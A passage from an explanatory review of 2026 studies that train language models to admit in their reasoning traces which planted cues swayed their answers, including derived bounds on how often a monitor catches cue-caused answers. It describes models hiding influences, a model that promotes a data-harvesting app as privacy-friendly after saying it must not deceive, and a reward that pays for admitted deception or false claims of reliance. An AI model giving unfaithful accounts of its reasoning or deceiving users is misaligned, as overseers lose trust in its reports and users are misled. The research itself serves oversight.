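√(detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate))

This score rose by 31 to 48 points across four tests. Training also beat the best attempt at prompting for faithful traces by 25 points for one large model and 35 for another.

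The gains held on six cues that were absent from training. On these cues, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 35 to 61, and a 235-billion-parameter model's score rose from 35 to 70. Task accuracy usually fell by one or two points.

Training worked much less well on cues that argue against an option, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect. Even when the researchers trained and tested the largest model on the same cues of this kind, its score rose only from 53 to 57. They also trained on general changes to the question, such as asking about "least" instead of "most". This raised the simulator's accuracy on the sentence test by about two points, and on two of the four tests the improvement came from more predictable answers, not better traces. They saw no transfer between training on cues and training on general changes.

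The model could simply have learned to mention cues. The low false-alarm rate rules out the crudest version of this, in which the model always credits the professor, because that would cause false alarms whenever its answer would have been the same anyway. In a variant of the experiment, the researchers put the cue only in the other version of the question, so the model had to say in advance what would sway it. It guessed, for example describing how it would treat a planted comment when the other version contained a professor's opinion. This suggests that the method works best when the cue is already in the question the model sees. It isn't evidence that the model lacks self-knowledge, because even perfect self-knowledge wouldn't have told it which cue to expect.

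The trained traces also have a recognisable form. In one example, a user asks whether eating a spouse's doughnut was unacceptable and says the answer is probably no. The trained model gives reasons for "yes", says it will adjust to the user's view, and answers "no". The trace correctly predicts that the model would answer "yes" without the user's opinion. This doesn't establish that the model first settled on "yes" internally and then changed its mind, which would require testing whether the trace matches the model's internal computation.

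### Knowing that a word mattered, and saying so

A model can learn to recognise an influence without learning to disclose it. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a word or a hint into questions and recorded whether the answer changed. For instance, if a story describes someone who stays late to finish a colleague's report, adding "secretly" might change the motive the model infers from kindness to taking credit.

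Researchers first trained two 8-billion-parameter models to say yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The correlation between the models' replies and the truth rose from −0.01 to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But when these models explained their answers, they still did not mention the inserted words they had learned to identify as changing them.

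Reinforcement learning did teach the models to disclose what influenced their answers. The reward was 1 if the explanation mentioned a word that had changed the answer, or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. The researchers balanced the two cases, so always mentioning the word would earn an average of 0.5. After training, the correlation between an inserted word's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. For hints about the answer, the paper reports 0.66 and 0.61, but these match its figures for the yes-or-no task exactly, so one pair may be an error.

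The skill carried over to new sets of questions but hardly at all to a new kind of cue. Llama, trained only on inserted words, reached 0.18 on hints. Qwen showed no transfer, and training on hints didn't help either model with inserted words. The models seem to have learned about a familiar kind of insertion rather than gained a general ability to report influences.

Cheah and colleagues also acknowledge that training can change which words affect the model's answers, while their labels record what changed the original model's answers. Some of the measured gain could therefore come from the model's answers moving towards the old labels. They didn't measure how training affected task performance. The models also wrote each explanation after the answer, so the explanation could disclose an influence on the answer but couldn't have helped produce it.

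### Self-distillation for disclosure

In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) used self-distillation to make traces more informative. (A different group wrote *Correlation or Causation*.) They built 3,810 pairs of prompts that differ only in added text, which supplies a missing fact, suggests an answer, asks for a deliberately wrong answer, or gives a reason to deceive someone. They trained each of three models in three ways, starting from the original model each time.

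In the off-policy version, the teacher is a frozen copy of the model that answers the prompt with the added text. It has private instructions to explain the text's role, including when it rejects the text or reaches the same answer independently. Another model screens the traces and makes small repairs without changing the answers. The student then trains on the traces without the private instructions. The teacher doesn't see the reference answer, so unless the added text gives that answer away, this version avoids the set-up that did so much harm in Lee and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

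In the on-policy version, the student writes the trace and the frozen copy scores each token twice, with and without private instructions. The target is a mixture of the two distributions:

*T*_mix = (1 − α) *T*_public + α *T*_private

A larger α gives the private instructions more influence. The loss gives more weight to tokens where the two distributions differ and excludes the final answer. For prompts that request a wrong or deceptive answer, the teacher's input also includes the correct or honest one.

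The third version uses reinforcement learning. A judge model checks whether the answer is the target, meaning the one the added text was meant to produce. In a separate call, it checks whether the trace adopts the added text as a reason and commits to that answer. The reward is 4 if both checks pass, −2 if only one does, and 0 if neither does.

#### How often does a monitor catch the answers a cue caused?

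A monitor model evaluates the students by reading each trace and judging whether the added cue influenced the answer. Its detection rate among target answers is easy to measure, but some of those answers would have appeared without the cue. Nobody can tell which ones, because the runs with and without the cue are separate.

Fu and colleagues derived limits on *c*, the monitor's detection rate among answers the cue caused. They credit a research note by Guan and colleagues, also from October 2026, with equivalent limits. Let *p₁* and *p₀* be the rates of the target answer with and without the cue, where *p₁* > *p₀*, and let *D* be the monitor's detection rate among all target answers given with the cue.

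At most *p₀* of the target answers could have appeared both with and without the cue. The cue therefore caused at least *p₁* − *p₀* of them, which as a share of all target answers given with the cue is

*R* = (*p₁* − *p₀*) / *p₁*

If the true share is *π* and the monitor flags a fraction *n* of the answers the cue didn't cause, then

*D* = *πc* + (1 − *π*)*n*

Since *n* lies between 0 and 1, *c* lies between (*D* + *π* − 1)/*π* and *D*/*π*. This range is widest when *π* is as small as possible, which is *R*, so

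max(0, (*D* + *R* − 1)/*R*) ≤ *c* ≤ min(1, *D*/*R*)

Suppose a model gives the target answer in 60% of runs with the cue and 20% without it, and the monitor flags half of the target answers given with the cue. Out of 100 runs with the cue, 60 give the target answer. The cue caused at least 40 of these 60 answers, and the monitor flags 30 of the 60. If all 30 flagged answers are among the 40 the cue caused, *c* is 30/40 = 0.75. If the flagged answers include all 20 of the others, only 10 are among the 40, and *c* is 10/40 = 0.25. The formula gives the same limits with *R* = 2/3 and *D* = 0.5.

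Earlier evaluations reported only the upper limit. If the model never gives the target answer without the cue, the two limits coincide.

#### Results by model

Each score in the table is one of these limits multiplied by the share of non-target answers that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged in runs with the cue. Each cell gives the lower and upper scores out of 100, averaged over three monitors.

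| Model | Before training | Off-policy | On-policy | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.0–68.5 | 71.0–75.9 | 68.7–75.0 | 70.8–73.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.6–67.5 | 67.4–70.3 | 65.2–69.6 | 64.9–70.2 |
| Mistral Small, 24B | 37.5–45.7 | 45.9–59.3 | 41.9–53.0 | 53.1–65.8 |

The upper score rose in all 27 combinations of model, method and monitor, and the lower score rose in 26. Mistral, which started lowest, gained the most, while some of the 9-billion-parameter model's gains were close to zero. The methods had different training budgets, and the off-policy version received more tuning, so the table doesn't show which method is best in general.

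No task accuracy figures are reported alongside these gains, so any loss of accuracy is unknown. The reinforcement-learning version is particularly concerning because it rewards deception as long as the trace admits it. A model earns 4 for openly following a request to deceive and 0 for ignoring it.

With GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor, the 4-billion-parameter model's upper score on logic questions with a suggested answer rose from 52.3 to 64.7 after on-policy training, but its lower score fell from 37.8 to 31.6. The new range contains the old one, so the true rate could have risen or fallen. With Qwen3-32B as the monitor on the same traces, the upper score fell by 5.8 points and the lower rose by 5.0. With Llama3.3-70B, both rose. Conclusions about a single task therefore depend heavily on the choice of monitor.

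The test questions came from different sources than the training questions but fell into the same twelve categories. The gains therefore held on new examples of familiar cues, a weaker result than Hase and Potts' success with cues left out of training. Fu and colleagues didn't test what happens when someone tells the model to hide its reasons.

#### Credit for a cue that changed nothing

Fu and colleagues say that higher scores do not establish better detection of caused answers or greater faithfulness. In the invented case, suppose the cue caused exactly 40 of the 60 target answers, and the monitor flags 20 of those and 10 of the other 20, so *c* is 0.5. If training then makes the model credit the cue in all 20 of the others, the monitor flags 40 of the 60, and the limits on *c* rise from 0.25 and 0.75 to 0.5 and 1. But *c* is still 0.5, and the model now gives a false reason in 10 more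 traces.

The training signals don't rule out false claims of relying on the added text, because none of them checks what the model would have answered without it. The reinforcement-learning reward even encourages such claims. Every suggested answer in the training data is correct, so a capable model will often reach it unaided. If the suggestion for the pens question is 31 and the model truthfully writes that it worked out 31 itself, the judge has instructions not to count that as relying on the suggestion, and the reward is −2. The model would get a reward of 4 for claiming to have followed the suggestion.

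The self-distillation versions are less exposed to this problem because their private instructions allow that the teacher may have agreed with the suggestion independently, and tell it not to invent reliance. But the teacher can only judge from the text whether it relied on the suggestion, and the screening model can only check that the teacher's account is consistent. The largest gains in the table, Mistral's under reinforcement learning, therefore come from the version that gives the least reason to believe the rationales became more faithful.

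One of the paper's examples is open to the same doubt. The model has to promote an app that is marketed as privacy-friendly but collects users' data, and the added text warns that downloads may fall if the model doesn't stress privacy. Before training, the 9-billion-parameter model wrote that it must refuse to deceive people, then promoted the app's privacy anyway. After training by any of the three methods, its trace connected that choice to the pressure for downloads or promotion, and all three monitors flagged it every time. The new traces fit the answer better, but the model might have promoted privacy without the pressure, because the task already said the app was marketed that way.

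One fix would be to combine this method with Hase and Potts' comparison. Developers would run the student several times without the cue and tell the on-policy teacher how often the answer changed. The teacher could then favour "the professor changed my mind" only when the cue probably did change the answer. To test whether the disclosed reason also helps produce the answer, researchers could delete that sentence from the trace and see whether the student goes back to 31.
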